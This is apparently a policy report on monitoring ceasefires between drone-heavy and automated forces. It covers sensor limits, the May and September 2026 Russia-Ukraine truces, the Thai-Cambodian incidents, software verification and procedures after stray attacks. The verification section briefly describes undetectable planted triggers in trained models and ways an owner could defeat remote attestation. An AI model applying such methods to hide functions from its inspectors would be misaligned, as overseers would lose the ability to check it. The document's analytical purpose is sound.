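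He also proposes buying equipment designed for monitoring a truce instead of for combat, training and maintaining properly before deployment, and telling the other side which systems are in use, for what purpose and under what limits. Announcing the limits would help most if they included a ceiling on return fire. The requirement for human approval would not have changed the outcome in May 2020, when officers approved all 30 rounds, but a ceiling of four rounds would have cut the reply by more than 85 per cent.

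North Korea is unlikely to sign any of this soon. It acknowledged the UN Command's request for information about the 2020 shooting but never formally responded, and Bosack notes that Seoul has not discussed drones for monitoring the zone with Pyongyang. South Korea could still set and announce a ceiling for its own guns. Russia and Ukraine would have to negotiate a new zone, so they could agree on ceilings for both sides before either army installed automatic guns along it.

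## Checking that the other side has stopped

If South Korea announced a ceiling on its return fire, North Korean officers would need a way to check whether that fire stayed below it. Every other promise in a ceasefire raises the same problem. The evidence on monitoring comes from human-commanded forces, mostly in Ukraine, so applying it to automated forces is extrapolation. The proposals for checking weapons' software are mostly untested in war.

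### Three claims to confirm

The parties may ask a monitor to confirm that no one is firing, that the weapons have left the front or are in locked stores, or that the weapons' software is set not to attack. A force can meet one of these conditions but not the others, for instance by locking up its howitzers while its planning software keeps assigning targets.

Monitors can detect shots by their noise, light and heat, and inspectors can count weapons in a store. But they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software is set to attack at midnight.

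| Claim | What a monitor can observe | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No one is firing | Explosions, gun flashes, aircraft on radar | Who fired, and whether on orders |
| The weapons have moved or are in locked stores | Convoys, empty firing positions, sealed buildings | Weapons that the owner never declared |
| The software is set not to attack | Almost nothing, unless the owner cooperates | Hidden functions, and any update after the inspection |

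### A line too long for people to watch

Kemp (2026), in *Enabling Peace*, a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, expects a ceasefire in Ukraine to leave a line of contact more than 1,000 kilometres long, with a buffer zone about 15 kilometres wide. The zone would cover about 15,000 square kilometres, half the area of Belgium, and much of that land is mined. Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, a RAND study, put the line at about 3,300 kilometres because they include the coast and the borders away from the main fighting.

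Past peacekeeping missions had roughly 100 peacekeepers per kilometre. Charap and colleagues calculate that Ukraine would need about 330,000 at that ratio, more than the United Nations has deployed worldwide. They therefore want sensors to do much of the monitoring. Russia and Ukraine already own plenty of sensors, but neither would trust the other's data. The RAND team says a neutral set would help the monitors see better.

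Kemp also wants sensors to support human monitors without replacing them, because people have to repair the equipment, interpret what it records and talk to frightened villagers. He suggests that if one side refuses advanced sensors, it should accept more human monitors, and vice versa.

### What the sensors pick up

*Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification* (Grand-Clément, UNIDIR, 2022) is the broadest comparison of the tools. Grand-Clément reviewed more than 60 ceasefire agreements from 2000 to 2021, interviewed 46 people and assessed 18 technologies against nine kinds of activity that monitors commonly check. No technology suited all nine, and most worked better on large activities than on small ones. She concluded that technology seems less suited to verification than to monitoring.

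Acoustic sensors can locate a gun by comparing when its sound arrives at different microphones. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone records the shot a second before another, the gun is 340 metres closer to it. Three or more microphones are usually enough to locate the gun. Seismic sensors can do the same with vibrations in the ground, and infrasound sensors pick up sound too low-pitched for people to hear, which carries much further.

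In a 2025 paper for the European Leadership Network, cited by Kemp, Dando and colleagues propose adapting the methods that scientists use to detect nuclear tests. A sensor network of this kind could register explosions across the entire conflict zone, including places no camera covers. However, engineers would have to bury some sensors in bunkers, and laying fibre-optic cable would require trenches close to the front.

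Drones weaken these methods. The sensors can locate a howitzer by the noise it makes when it fires, but an FPV drone takes off almost silently and explodes at its target, so they locate only the target. Counter-battery radar has a similar weakness because it relies on a shell's predictable arc, whereas a drone can turn several times on the way. Charap and colleagues recommend hanging such radars from tethered balloons over the open steppe in eastern Ukraine. This should work well against artillery but would be much less useful for identifying who launched a drone.

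Satellites are good at showing change, such as tanks that have left a depot, but poor at spotting small drones. In the sharpest commercial images one pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so an FPV drone would fill a pixel or two. Cloud blocks ordinary satellite cameras but not radar satellites, which usually show less detail. Most satellites pass over a place only briefly, so an army that knows the timetable can move its launchers between passes.

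Monitors can use their own drones to look more closely. According to Kemp, a patrol could launch a small quadcopter with a range of about 5 kilometres from its vehicle, while the largest types can stay up for 20 hours or more. Charap and colleagues prefer fixed cameras, acoustic sensors and balloons in towns, because residents who have spent years hiding from drones may not care whose drone is overhead. Bad weather can ground drones and blind cameras. Radar works in the dark and through cloud, but hills and trees can hide a low-flying drone, and a small drone can look like a bird.

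Radio detection would pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot. Kemp suggests placing listening posts along the edge of the buffer zone to flag any unauthorised signal, and reserving a few frequencies for the monitors' own aircraft. A drone on a fibre-optic cable sends no radio signal, and neither does one that finds its target by itself, so the listening posts will detect less as a force becomes more automated.

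### Signed identification for drones

Monitors could distinguish permitted drones from intruders electronically. Kemp describes a proposal by Benjamin Cook, who writes about drone warfare, for every authorised drone to broadcast a rapidly changing digital signature. Both sides would share a ledger of valid signatures. A receiver could immediately check any drone, and one without a valid signature would set off an alarm.

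A valid signature proves which drone is flying, but not what it carries. A missing signature may just mean that the transmitter has failed, and it doesn't show which side sent the drone. Kemp notes that cheap drones make false-flag attacks easy.

These gaps matter less if only the monitors may fly in the buffer zone, or below an agreed height such as 3,000 metres. Signed identification would also protect the monitors from automated air defences. Each side could program these defences never to shoot at aircraft with the monitors' signatures, although an attacker who stole a signing key could then fly past them.

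### Twelve alarms and two violations

Even an accurate monitoring system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that each day a stretch of front has two real violations and 1,000 harmless events that might resemble an attack, such as thunder, flocks of birds and quarry blasts. If the system detects 95 per cent of violations and wrongly raises an alarm for 1 per cent of the harmless events, it will average about ten false alarms a day and about two correct ones.

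If 1,000 harmless events and 2 violations occur each day, and a monitoring system raises an alarm for 1% of the harmless events and 95% of the violations, it will produce 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 false alarms and 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 real ones a day. An alarm is therefore about five times as likely to be false as real.

Buying a more sensitive system hardly helps, because the false alarms come from harmless events, which far outnumber violations.

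| System | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 10 | 1.9 | 16% | One every 10 days |
| 100% detection, 1% false alarms | 10 | 2 | 17% | None |
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 1 | 1.9 | 66% | One every 10 days |
| Two independent sensors of the original quality must agree | 0.1 | 1.8 | 95% | One every 5 days |

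Requiring two sensors to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but doubles the number of missed violations. The two sensors must also fail for different reasons. The same thunderclap may register as gunfire on two microphones, but a microphone and a radar rarely make the same error. This is a good reason to mix sensor types, as Grand-Clément, Kemp, and Charap and colleagues all recommend.

Each alarm also becomes less likely to be real as violations become rarer. If violations fell from two a day to two a month, the original system would still produce about 300 false alarms a month. A side that wanted to hide an attack could cause more false alarms by flying unarmed drones to the edge of the buffer zone every night. Software that returned fire on every alarm would fire about ten times a day when there had been no attack.

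### What the OSCE mission learned

The longest trial of these tools in Ukraine was the Special Monitoring Mission of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which both Russia and Ukraine belong. The mission's unarmed civilian monitors watched the war in the Donbas from 2014 until Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, using patrols, cameras, acoustic sensors, satellite images and drones. In 2024 Alexander Hug, the mission's deputy head until 2018, published a monograph on its experience, which Kemp draws on heavily.

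The mission recorded more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017 alone, counting individual explosions and bursts of fire. But it had no mandate to say who was responsible, as Charap and colleagues point out. The Minsk agreements, which set the terms of the ceasefire, also included no way to settle disputes over incidents or punish violations. Hug concluded that more information does not lead to more compliance unless the parties have agreed how to attribute violations and follow them up.

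The mission published its reports, and each side could quote the parts that suited it. Kemp warns that publicly listing violations without saying who committed them helps the parties blame each other and question the monitors' objectivity. He also wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a violation, because nobody can usefully report every burst of rifle fire.

Armed men shot at the mission's cameras and drones, and others jammed the drones' signals. On 27 October 2018 the mission lost contact with one of its long-range drones near the Russian border. The drone had been following a convoy of trucks at night and had just spotted an air-defence missile system. Whoever was responsible presumably wanted to stop the mission from watching the convoy. France and Germany said that the evidence pointed to Russia and the separatists it backed, but Moscow rejected the accusation.

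Kemp considers the mission's experience only partly relevant today, because sensors have improved and both armies have become much better at disrupting them. The mission's political difficulties seem more likely to recur. It found that the parties could easily see monitoring as intelligence gathering. Automation would probably strengthen that suspicion, because a recording of how a drone swarm manoeuvres might help the enemy defeat it.

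### Can monitoring provoke violations?

Ceasefire researchers Valerie Sticher and Aly Verjee question whether more observation always reduces violence. Kemp summarises their 2023 article and a later one by Verjee (2025). Armed groups often expect fewer consequences for attacking a camera or drone than for obstructing human monitors. They may also attack a sensor to test how much the monitors can see and how they will react. Human monitors can also attract fire through what the 2023 article calls "third-party signaling violations", which a party commits partly to send the observers a message.

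Ceasefires with monitoring arrangements last significantly longer than others, according to research that Grand-Clément cites, and Charap and colleagues also found that third-party monitoring is associated with more durable peace. This is weaker evidence that monitoring makes ceasefires last than it seems, because governments that mean to keep a ceasefire are more willing to accept monitors. Sticher and Verjee similarly argue that a party can signal it is serious by accepting measures that make cheating harder.

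The number of recorded violations cannot show whether cameras reduce the shooting. A mission that installs 100 more cameras will record more violations even if the shooting stays the same, and attacks on the cameras themselves can add to the total. A fairer test would compare deaths or shell damage before and after the cameras are installed, because those figures depend less on the number of sensors.

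Kemp proposes marking the monitors' equipment clearly and treating any attack on it as a ceasefire violation. Charap and colleagues also want the agreement to set consequences for interference. An automated force might commit fewer provocations meant to impress a third party, but its commanders might still want to impress one. A commander who wanted to test the monitors could also blame the loss of a camera on a targeting error.

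### Two truces without a referee

Russia and Ukraine tried short truces in May and September 2026 with no neutral monitors, so each side relied on its own count.

The US-mediated truce in May ran from the 9th to the 11th. *Ukraine and Russia fight on despite US-mediated ceasefire* (Pruchnicka and Papachristou, 2026) reports that on the last day Russia's defence ministry accused Ukraine of 23,802 violations, more than five a minute. Ukraine's General Staff reported 180 battlefield clashes in 24 hours. Russia said its troops had only responded in kind, and Zelensky said Ukrainian troops were responding and defending their positions.

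The two counts could describe the same fighting, even though they look irreconcilable. At 180 clashes a day, there would have been about 450 by the time of the Russian announcement. If Ukrainian troops fired around fifty times in each, that would account for the entire Russian figure, but it would not show who started any of the clashes. The ministry's number is also suspiciously exact for a front of 1,200 kilometres. Neither government published anything that would let an outsider check its count.

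The truce seems to have held for large-scale air and missile attacks. Zelensky said that Moscow had refrained from them, and he had every reason to report any that happened. Millions of people can see a raid by hundreds of drones, whereas a single drone over a trench may be visible only to the men in it. This fits Grand-Clément's finding that monitoring works better on large activities, and it suggests that a truce limited to long-range strikes needs less third-party monitoring than one along the front.

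The truce in September was narrower still. On 5 September Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, announced that Putin had ordered a three-day halt to strikes on Kyiv while two American envoys visited, "starting at midnight today", according to Associated Press' *Putin orders a 72-hour pause in strikes on Kyiv* (2026). Peskov did not clarify which midnight he meant, according to Myronyshena's *Russia, Ukraine agree to halt aerial strikes on each other’s capitals* (2026). Zelensky replied at 5.21 pm that Ukraine would halt air strikes on Moscow immediately, until the end of 7 September. The two sides had therefore announced separate truces, each with its own start and end.

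Attacks elsewhere in Ukraine continued. By the next morning, Ukraine had logged impacts at 11 sites from jet-powered drones, decoys and cruise missiles (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine logged impacts at 11 sites*). The order covered only Kyiv, so strikes outside the capital did not break it, even if they looked like a breach to the people under attack.

Russian drones and missiles hit Kyiv overnight into 8 September, killing two people and injuring at least ten, according to Associated Press' *Russian Strikes On Ukrainian Capital Kill 2 People, Ending Pause In Attacks* (2026). Whether the attack broke Putin's order depends on which midnight Peskov meant. If the three days began at the start of 5 September, they were over by the end of the 7th. The more natural reading, since he was speaking in the daytime, is that they began at the end of 5 September and ran through the 8th, in which case the attack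 broke the order.

Neutral monitors could have recorded the minute of every impact in Kyiv, but they could not have judged whether the order had been breached without knowing the hours it covered. They could also have done little about the energy truce that Trump announced a week later because, according to Meduza, neither side had stopped its strikes.

### Weapons in locked stores

Checking stored weapons is an older and more settled practice than counting shots. The owner declares what it has and where, inspectors count it, and sensors then monitor the building. Kemp suggests a perimeter system that would detect any movement into or out of the store. Grand-Clément lists radio tags, which let an inspector read a whole inventory at once without opening each crate.

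Moving weapons back gives less protection than it used to. A howitzer 50 kilometres behind the line cannot hit anything across it, and it needs at least an hour or two to return. But for a long-range drone that cruises at 180 kilometres an hour, every 100 kilometres of withdrawal adds only 33 minutes to its flight. Locking and sealing these drones therefore matters more than moving them back.

Small drones are also easy to hide. If a folded FPV drone takes up a box 40 centimetres square and 15 deep, then 20,000 of them fit into seven or eight shipping containers. Inspectors could confirm that the declared drones were still in storage, but couldn't rule out a similar number in an undeclared warehouse. Factories would also keep making them, at a rate of thousands a day in both Russia and Ukraine. It might work better to inspect things that are harder to hide or replace, such as the launchers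 for large drones and missiles, or to store detonators separately from the drones.

### What the software is set to do

The software claim matters most for an automated force and is by far the hardest to check. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) examines a closely related problem. Gubrud and Altmann are physicists and members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. They wanted a treaty that would ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves but still allow remotely operated ones. A permitted weapon might differ from a banned one by a single software switch.

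According to one analysis, it is "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon has no hidden autonomous option, and states would refuse an inspection thorough enough to try. A ceasefire monitor would face the same difficulty with a hidden option to resume the attack. The code for it could sit anywhere among millions of lines and run only on a certain date or after a certain signal. No army would willingly let a rival read its targeting software, because the rival might learn how to fool it. An inspection is valid only until the next update, which can reach the whole force in minutes.

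Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed to check each attack afterwards. The operator's console would record what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and identity codes from physical keys that the operator and commander had to carry. The state would keep this record. A device on the console would compute a hash of the record and store it with the time. They called the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open to everyone.

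A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, but nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash. Inspectors could therefore collect hashes regularly without learning any military secrets, and a thief who stole the hashes would learn none either.

A second glass box on the weapon would record the time of firing and receive the console's hash by radio. If the hash was timestamped before the shot, a person at that console could have ordered it. If the weapon fired with no hash, the state would have to explain why. In a dispute, the state would hand over the full record, and inspectors would check that it matched the hash they already held.

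For a ceasefire, such a system could show whether a registered weapon had fired after the effective time and whether someone had ordered it to. But a one-way attack drone would destroy its own glass box, leaving inspectors with only the console's record. An autonomous weapon may have no console, in which case the useful record would be the command that activated it. An unregistered weapon would leave no record.

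Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that such measures, together with routine inspections and each country's own intelligence, should be enough, because no state would risk exposure for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". This is persuasive for a peacetime treaty. During a ceasefire, however, the benefit of a surprise attack may be large and immediate, and a government that intends to win the war within days will not worry much about an inquiry into its records.

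Computer scientists have since made records of this kind much harder to falsify without detection. The basic technique, which Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed in 1991, is to include the hash of each record in the next one. Altering or deleting an old entry then changes every later hash, so a monitor who holds only the newest hash can detect it. In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree, which makes checking faster. Proving that one event belongs to a log of 80 million events could take 800 megabytes with a simple chain, but took 3 kilobytes with the tree. Web browsers now rely on similarly built public logs to catch fraudulent website certificates.

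A tamper-evident log can reveal changes to its entries, but not a launch that the software never recorded. Monitors would need to compare the log with outside evidence, for example by checking whether an explosion that seismic sensors detected has a matching entry.

Remote attestation lets a device prove what software it is running. A chip computes the hash of each program as it loads and signs the result with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The inspector compares the signed hash with that of the approved version. Many computers and phones have such chips. For small devices without one, Arvind Seshadri and colleagues proposed in 2004 to time the device while it computed a checksum of its entire memory in random order. A device hiding extra code would need additional steps and answer too slowly. Claude Castelluccia and colleagues showed in 2009 that attackers could defeat schemes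 of this type.

Attestation normally protects an owner who trusts the manufacturer against an outside attacker. In a ceasefire, the owner is the one suspected of cheating, and may also have built the drone and the chip. The owner could copy the secret key out of the chip in its own laboratory, or connect the chip to a computer that runs the approved software while another computer flies the drone. The parties might reduce this risk by fitting chips from a neutral supplier, with seals that break when somebody opens the case, but each side would then have to allow foreign electronics in its weapons.

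Even genuine attestation proves only which program is running, so someone must still establish that the approved program is harmless. If it includes a neural network, reading the code will not reveal how the network responds to every image. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a hidden trigger that no practical amount of testing from outside will find. A drone with harmless software can still attack if its headquarters sends it a new target, so inspectors would have to cover the command system as well as the weapons.

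Attestation might still be useful against large-scale cheating. Suppose inspectors may check 300 drones, chosen at random, from a declared force of 20,000. The chance of finding at least one reprogrammed drone is about 95 per cent if the owner has secretly reprogrammed 200 of the 20,000, but only about 26 per cent if it has reprogrammed 20. Random checks could therefore deter a government from preparing its whole force for a surprise attack, provided it has declared the drones it means to use.

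## Handling shots fired after the deadline

Random checks may deter a government from secretly reprogramming its whole force, but a single faulty drone can still attack. Suppose a ceasefire starts at noon, and at 12.40 pm a drone hits a barracks and kills two soldiers. The government that owns the drone says nobody ordered the attack, and the other government has to decide whether the ceasefire is over. No government has yet had to make this decision about an automated force. The incidents described here involved people handling mines, shells and one cruise missile, so applying their lessons to automated forces is extrapolation.

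### Articles 40 and 41

The Hague Regulations treat a violation differently depending on who committed it. Under Article 40, if one party commits a "serious violation", the other may denounce the armistice (declare it over) and, in urgent cases, resume fighting immediately. Under Article 41, if private persons violate the armistice on their own initiative, the injured party may only demand punishment of the offenders and, if necessary, compensation for its losses.

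The Regulations do not define "serious" or "urgent" and do not name anyone to judge, so the injured side decides for itself. It is also unclear whether a soldier who fires without orders counts as a private person or as acting for his government. A soldier is hardly a private person, but if every such shot counted as a serious violation by the government, a single shot from a drunken sentry could give the other side grounds to end the armistice.

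Article 3 of the *Convention respecting the laws and customs of war on land* (1907), the treaty to which the Regulations belong, makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for breaches of the Regulations. A state may therefore owe compensation for the sentry's shot even if the shot was not serious enough to let the enemy resume the war.

### A mine in November, a blast in January

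Thailand and Cambodia fought over their border in July 2025, and on 26 October their prime ministers signed a declaration meant to secure the truce. Over the next two months, two explosions injured Thai soldiers. Thailand's response to the first resembled what Article 40 allows, and its response to the second was closer to Article 41.

On 10 November 2025 a Thai sergeant on patrol stepped on a mine and lost his right foot. Thailand suspended the agreement the same day (Taha, *Thailand suspends Cambodia peace deal after landmine blast*, 2025). The Thai defence minister said the army was still investigating whether the mine was old or new (Khaosod English, *Thailand Threatens to Suspend Truce Deal with Cambodia*, 2025).

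By that evening the Thai army had decided that the mine was new. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), in *Summary of Press Briefing on the Thailand - Cambodia Border Situation*, reported that four people were injured and that investigators had found fragments of a PMN-2 anti-personnel mine and three more PMN-2s around the crater. Thailand postponed the promised release of 18 Cambodian prisoners until Cambodia showed accountability. It called on Cambodia to express regret to the families, investigate, and prevent a recurrence, all with observers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) involved.

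Cambodia's Ministry of National Defence (2025) expressed regret but denied laying any new mines. It said the patrol had walked into a minefield left over from past conflicts. It also said that front-line troops on both sides had been in contact and the area was calm. CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia* reports an exchange of fire the next day, 12 November, which Cambodia said killed a civilian.

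The ASEAN observers visited the site on 14 November. Ten days later, the Thai armed forces announced the observers' finding that the mines were newly laid, according to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release on the Findings of the ASEAN Observation Team* (2025). Cambodia had some reason to question the finding, because the team was based in Thailand and the Thai military had arranged the visit. Three intact mines beside a crater are still fairly strong evidence. But the finding came two weeks after Thailand had acted, too late to affect its decision.

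Fighting in December killed dozens of people and displaced around a million, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The suspension was probably only one cause, since the border dispute is about a century old. In Thailand's defence, it had paused its obligations rather than attacked, and few governments would keep releasing prisoners if they believed the other side was laying mines during a truce.

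A new truce began at noon on 27 December 2025. On 6 January, an explosion slightly injured a Thai soldier near Chong Bok. The Thai army accused Cambodia of violating the ceasefire by firing mortar rounds. It then reported that the Cambodian side had contacted a Thai unit and blamed an operational error. Thailand did not shoot back. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) promised a formal protest and demanded an apology, while the army warned that it might take "defensive countermeasures" if such errors happened again.

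A Cambodian general wrote to the Thai regional command that day, saying that soldiers cleaning up a base had been burning rubbish at 7.27 am when a leftover munition in the pile exploded and injured two of them, according to The Nation's *Cambodia tells Thailand blast near Chong Bok was an accident* (2026). Bosack describes Cambodia's explanation as a negligent discharge, although this account did not involve a weapon being fired. A joint examination of the fragments could probably have shown whether a mortar round had crossed the border.

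Several things may explain why Thailand was more restrained in January. The injury was minor, both countries had just been through three weeks of war, and the Cambodians got in touch quickly. The new truce also provided for border coordination units to deal with incidents on the spot. We can't tell from two cases which of these mattered most. But in January Thailand heard an explanation before it decided what to do about the truce, and negotiators can copy that most easily.

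### Whose act is a malfunction?

A drone that attacks by mistake fits neither article well. On one view, its attack is the state's own act, because the state built or bought the drone, armed it and launched it, and a machine is not a private person acting on its own initiative. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission set out the rule that a state is responsible for the official conduct of its armed forces even when they disobey instructions. Holding states responsible even for mistaken attacks would also give armies a strong reason to test their stop orders before a ceasefire.

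Any large force will probably have some stragglers. Under a strict rule, a government that regretted signing could wait until one of them killed somebody and then lawfully resume the war.

Treating the attack as an accident would avoid this, since nobody chose it. But a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that it is difficult to signal that a software failure was an accident. Article 41 would also give the injured side little satisfaction, because there may be no offender to punish.

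Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre point out in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that an autonomous system can work as programmed and still do something its commander would not have wanted. If a drone attacks returning villagers because nobody updated its instructions for the ceasefire, the attack is much closer to an act of the state than one caused by a broken radio.

A new rule could separate liability for damage from the right to end the ceasefire. The owner would pay for the damage whatever the cause. The other side could end the ceasefire only if the evidence showed that the attack was ordered, if the owner refused to follow an agreed procedure, or if the same fault caused another attack after the owner had had time to ground the weapons with that fault. This would let the injured side judge the owner by its behaviour in the next few hours instead of its intentions at 12.40.

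A dishonest government could still exploit this rule to carry out one attack and then pay compensation. The rule should therefore exclude attacks by many weapons at once, and attacks on targets whose loss would help prepare an offensive, such as air-defence radars and command posts. The best rule depends largely on how often weapons malfunction. If malfunctions are very rare, a strict rule does little harm, but if every large ceasefire will have a dozen of them, a strict rule makes ceasefires almost impossible to keep.

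### Six steps after a stray shot

An agreement could set out the procedure as follows. The times are illustrations, and commanders would have to test whether they could meet them.

| Step | Owner of the weapon | Side that came under fire | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Grounds every weapon of the same type and software version | Intercepts incoming weapons but does not return fire | 5 minutes |
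| Notify | Reports what fired and what else may be coming | Reports where it hit and any casualties | 15 minutes |
| Preserve records | Copies the logs and deposits a hash of them | Guards the wreckage | 2 hours |
| Investigate jointly | Shows the logs to neutral engineers | Admits the joint team to the site | Start within 24 hours |
| Compensate or punish | Pays, and disciplines anyone at fault | Accepts payment as settling the claim | 30 days |
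| Resume | Repairs, tests and returns the weapons to service | Lifts its own restrictions | When a joint commission closes the case |

The owner of a weapon that fires after the deadline should notify the other side without waiting to learn the cause. India did not do this in March 2022, when one of its BrahMos cruise missiles landed in a thinly populated part of Pakistan. The missile hurt nobody, but people feared that Pakistan might respond in kind (Wallin and Reddie, 2023, *Time to Act*). India took two days to say publicly that the launch was an accident, and Pakistan complained that India had not used the military hotline. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India investigated alone and dismissed three air force officers that August.

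If a stray drone is still in the air, its owner can give the other side the drone's position, course and speed and ask it to shoot the drone down. This is more convincing than an apology because a government that had ordered the attack would be unlikely to help the enemy stop it, although it might sacrifice one drone to make a later excuse more believable. The method works for a slow drone with hours left to fly, but not for a ballistic missile that lands within minutes.

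The owner will want to repair the fault by sending corrected software to every drone of the same type at once, but the update may overwrite the evidence. Engineers should therefore copy the memory of several grounded drones before they change anything, since those copies and the launch record may be all that is left to examine.

Armies will be as reluctant to share these records as their targeting software, because transparency that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses, a trade-off that Lamberth and Scharre (2023) describe. The parties could limit the inspection to one weapon and a few hours, and have neutral engineers answer only set questions: whether anyone ordered the attack, whether the weapon received the stop order, and whether other weapons are likely to have the same fault. The answers would be less persuasive than the full log, but armies are more likely to allow this kind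 of inspection.

The Korean Armistice obliged commanders to punish their own personnel who violated it. In an automated force, an investigation might find an officer who skipped the practice stop order or an engineer who approved an untested update. Sometimes it will find that nobody was careless, and compensation will have to be enough. Punishing someone just to satisfy the other side would discourage crews from reporting faults.

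The procedure needs to end with someone formally closing the case. Otherwise, the grounded weapons stay grounded, the side that was fired on keeps its troops on alert, and both sides will remember the incident as an unanswered attack when the next one occurs.

### What counts as a violation

The parties have to settle the definitions before the deadline, because neither will accept a new one after its people have been killed. The Thai-Cambodian truce of December 2025 forbade "unprovoked firing" and any violation of the agreement under any circumstances, but its terms, as printed by Thailand's Government Public Relations Department in *Thailand and Cambodia Sign Joint Statement Agreeing to Immediate Ceasefire* (2025), did not define provocation or mention accidents.

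Under the same terms, Thailand would return the 18 prisoners once both sides had fully maintained the ceasefire for 72 hours. This trial period suits human armies reasonably well. With an automated force, however, most stray attacks would probably come during that period, while late drones were still landing and headquarters were still looking for weapons that had lost contact. A condition that allowed no shots at all would then fail even if both governments were sincere.

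The parties could instead agree to tolerate a limited number of stray events, with the limit falling over time. If a force averages 20 stray events and its weapons fail independently, it will have more than 30 in only about one ceasefire in 75. The parties might therefore allow each side 30 on the first day and five on the second, and require a full investigation of any that occur after the third. Most stray events would not hit anything, so a lower limit for attacks that kill people would make sense.

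A government that wants peace could launch 200 stray attacks because of one faulty update, so exceeding the limit on attacks after the deadline should trigger an emergency meeting rather than end the ceasefire automatically.

A commander told that 30 strays are acceptable might also treat the allowance as permission to hit 30 chosen targets. To discourage this, each side could give a neutral body a list at noon of the weapons it has lost contact with, including their serial numbers and last known positions. A late attack would count as a stray only if the weapon was on the list, and the agreement would cap the list's length. A side could still cheat by listing weapons it meant to use, but a strike far from a weapon's declared position would expose the cheating. Staying within the limit would only keep the other side from gaining the right to end the ceasefire, and the owner would still pay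 for every hit.

### Hotlines and joint commissions

A notification is useful only if the other side receives and believes it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. The heads of military operations in India and Pakistan used their hotline to agree the ceasefire of May 2025. But India was silent in 2022 because its officials did not use the hotline, so an agreement should make the call compulsory.

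The December truce set up contacts at two levels. Border coordination units deal with incidents locally, and the defence ministers and armed forces chiefs keep direct lines for urgent matters the units cannot settle. This is sensible because most incidents are too small for a minister, and a local officer can often see what happened.

Joint commissions handle incidents that a telephone call cannot settle. The Korean Armistice created a Military Armistice Commission with five officers from each side. It could send joint teams to investigate violations in the demilitarised zone, but it could not make either side accept a finding. It held more than 450 full meetings, many of which consisted largely of accusations. North Korea stopped attending in the early 1990s after the UN Command appointed a South Korean general as its senior member on the commission.

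ASEAN's observers have the same weakness. *Asean monitors* (Beltran, 2026) reports analysts' concern that the observers, who have no enforcement powers, may end up validating each side's propaganda. On 5 July 2026, an explosion wounded four Cambodian soldiers minutes after they had passed a Thai patrol on the other side of a barbed-wire fence. The two armies investigated separately. Thailand had cleared its own troops by the end of the day (Xinhua, *4 Cambodian soldiers wounded in border blast near Thailand*, 2026), while Cambodia opened its own inquiry (Agence Kampuchea Presse, *Four Cambodian Soldiers Injured in Explosion Near Cambodia-Thailand Border*, 2026). The truce survived, and the observers were still at work in October.

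### From ships to autonomous weapons

The usual model for preventing accidents between rival forces is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It required ships to keep clear of each other and banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. The two navies reported incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. Horowitz judges that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

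The agreement also shows how old rules can fail to cover new weapons. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and hit it, destroying it. Shugart (2024) argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* that this would have violated the agreement if the drone had been a crewed aircraft.

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for air and sea. States would set rules for how their autonomous systems behave around each other, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult through military channels, perhaps including a hotline. The rules would cover outward behaviour, because a rival can observe what a drone does but not its code.

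They also suggested that a state could announce a "shoot-second" posture, in which its autonomous systems fire only if somebody fires at them first. They argued that the arrangement could be stable if every state adopted it. However, a single accidental shot could upset it unless both forces also limited their return fire.

Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged several weaknesses in their proposal. The United States and China had already signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but dangerous incidents continued. States also abandon rules that put them at too great a disadvantage in war, as Germany did when its submarines could not safely surface to warn merchant ships before attacking. Horowitz added in 2026 that such an agreement would work best in peacetime, and that some uncertainty about a system's level of autonomy would always remain. A ceasefire falls between peace and war,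 so conditions would be harder than those the proposal was designed for.

Progress has been slow. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether the agreement was feasible, and a workshop where one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before. CNAS (2024) then published proposals for uncrewed systems, aimed mainly at incidents between the United States and China. Horowitz's 2026 article still describes the agreement as something governments might negotiate. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI, but it sets general norms and does not specify whom an officer should call when a drone crosses a border.

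### Can people settle it in time?

On 6 January 2026, the Thai task force reported an explosion at 7.40 am, 13 minutes after the time Cambodia gave for it. The Cambodians then made contact, and officers on both sides had the rest of the morning to calm down. The Vietnamese researcher Ngô Di Lân imagines the next clash on the Thai-Cambodian border involving loitering munitions and ground robots, which could go from detection to detonation in seconds and leave no real chance for anyone to intervene. He proposes an ASEAN incidents hotline and a human veto over any lethal action.

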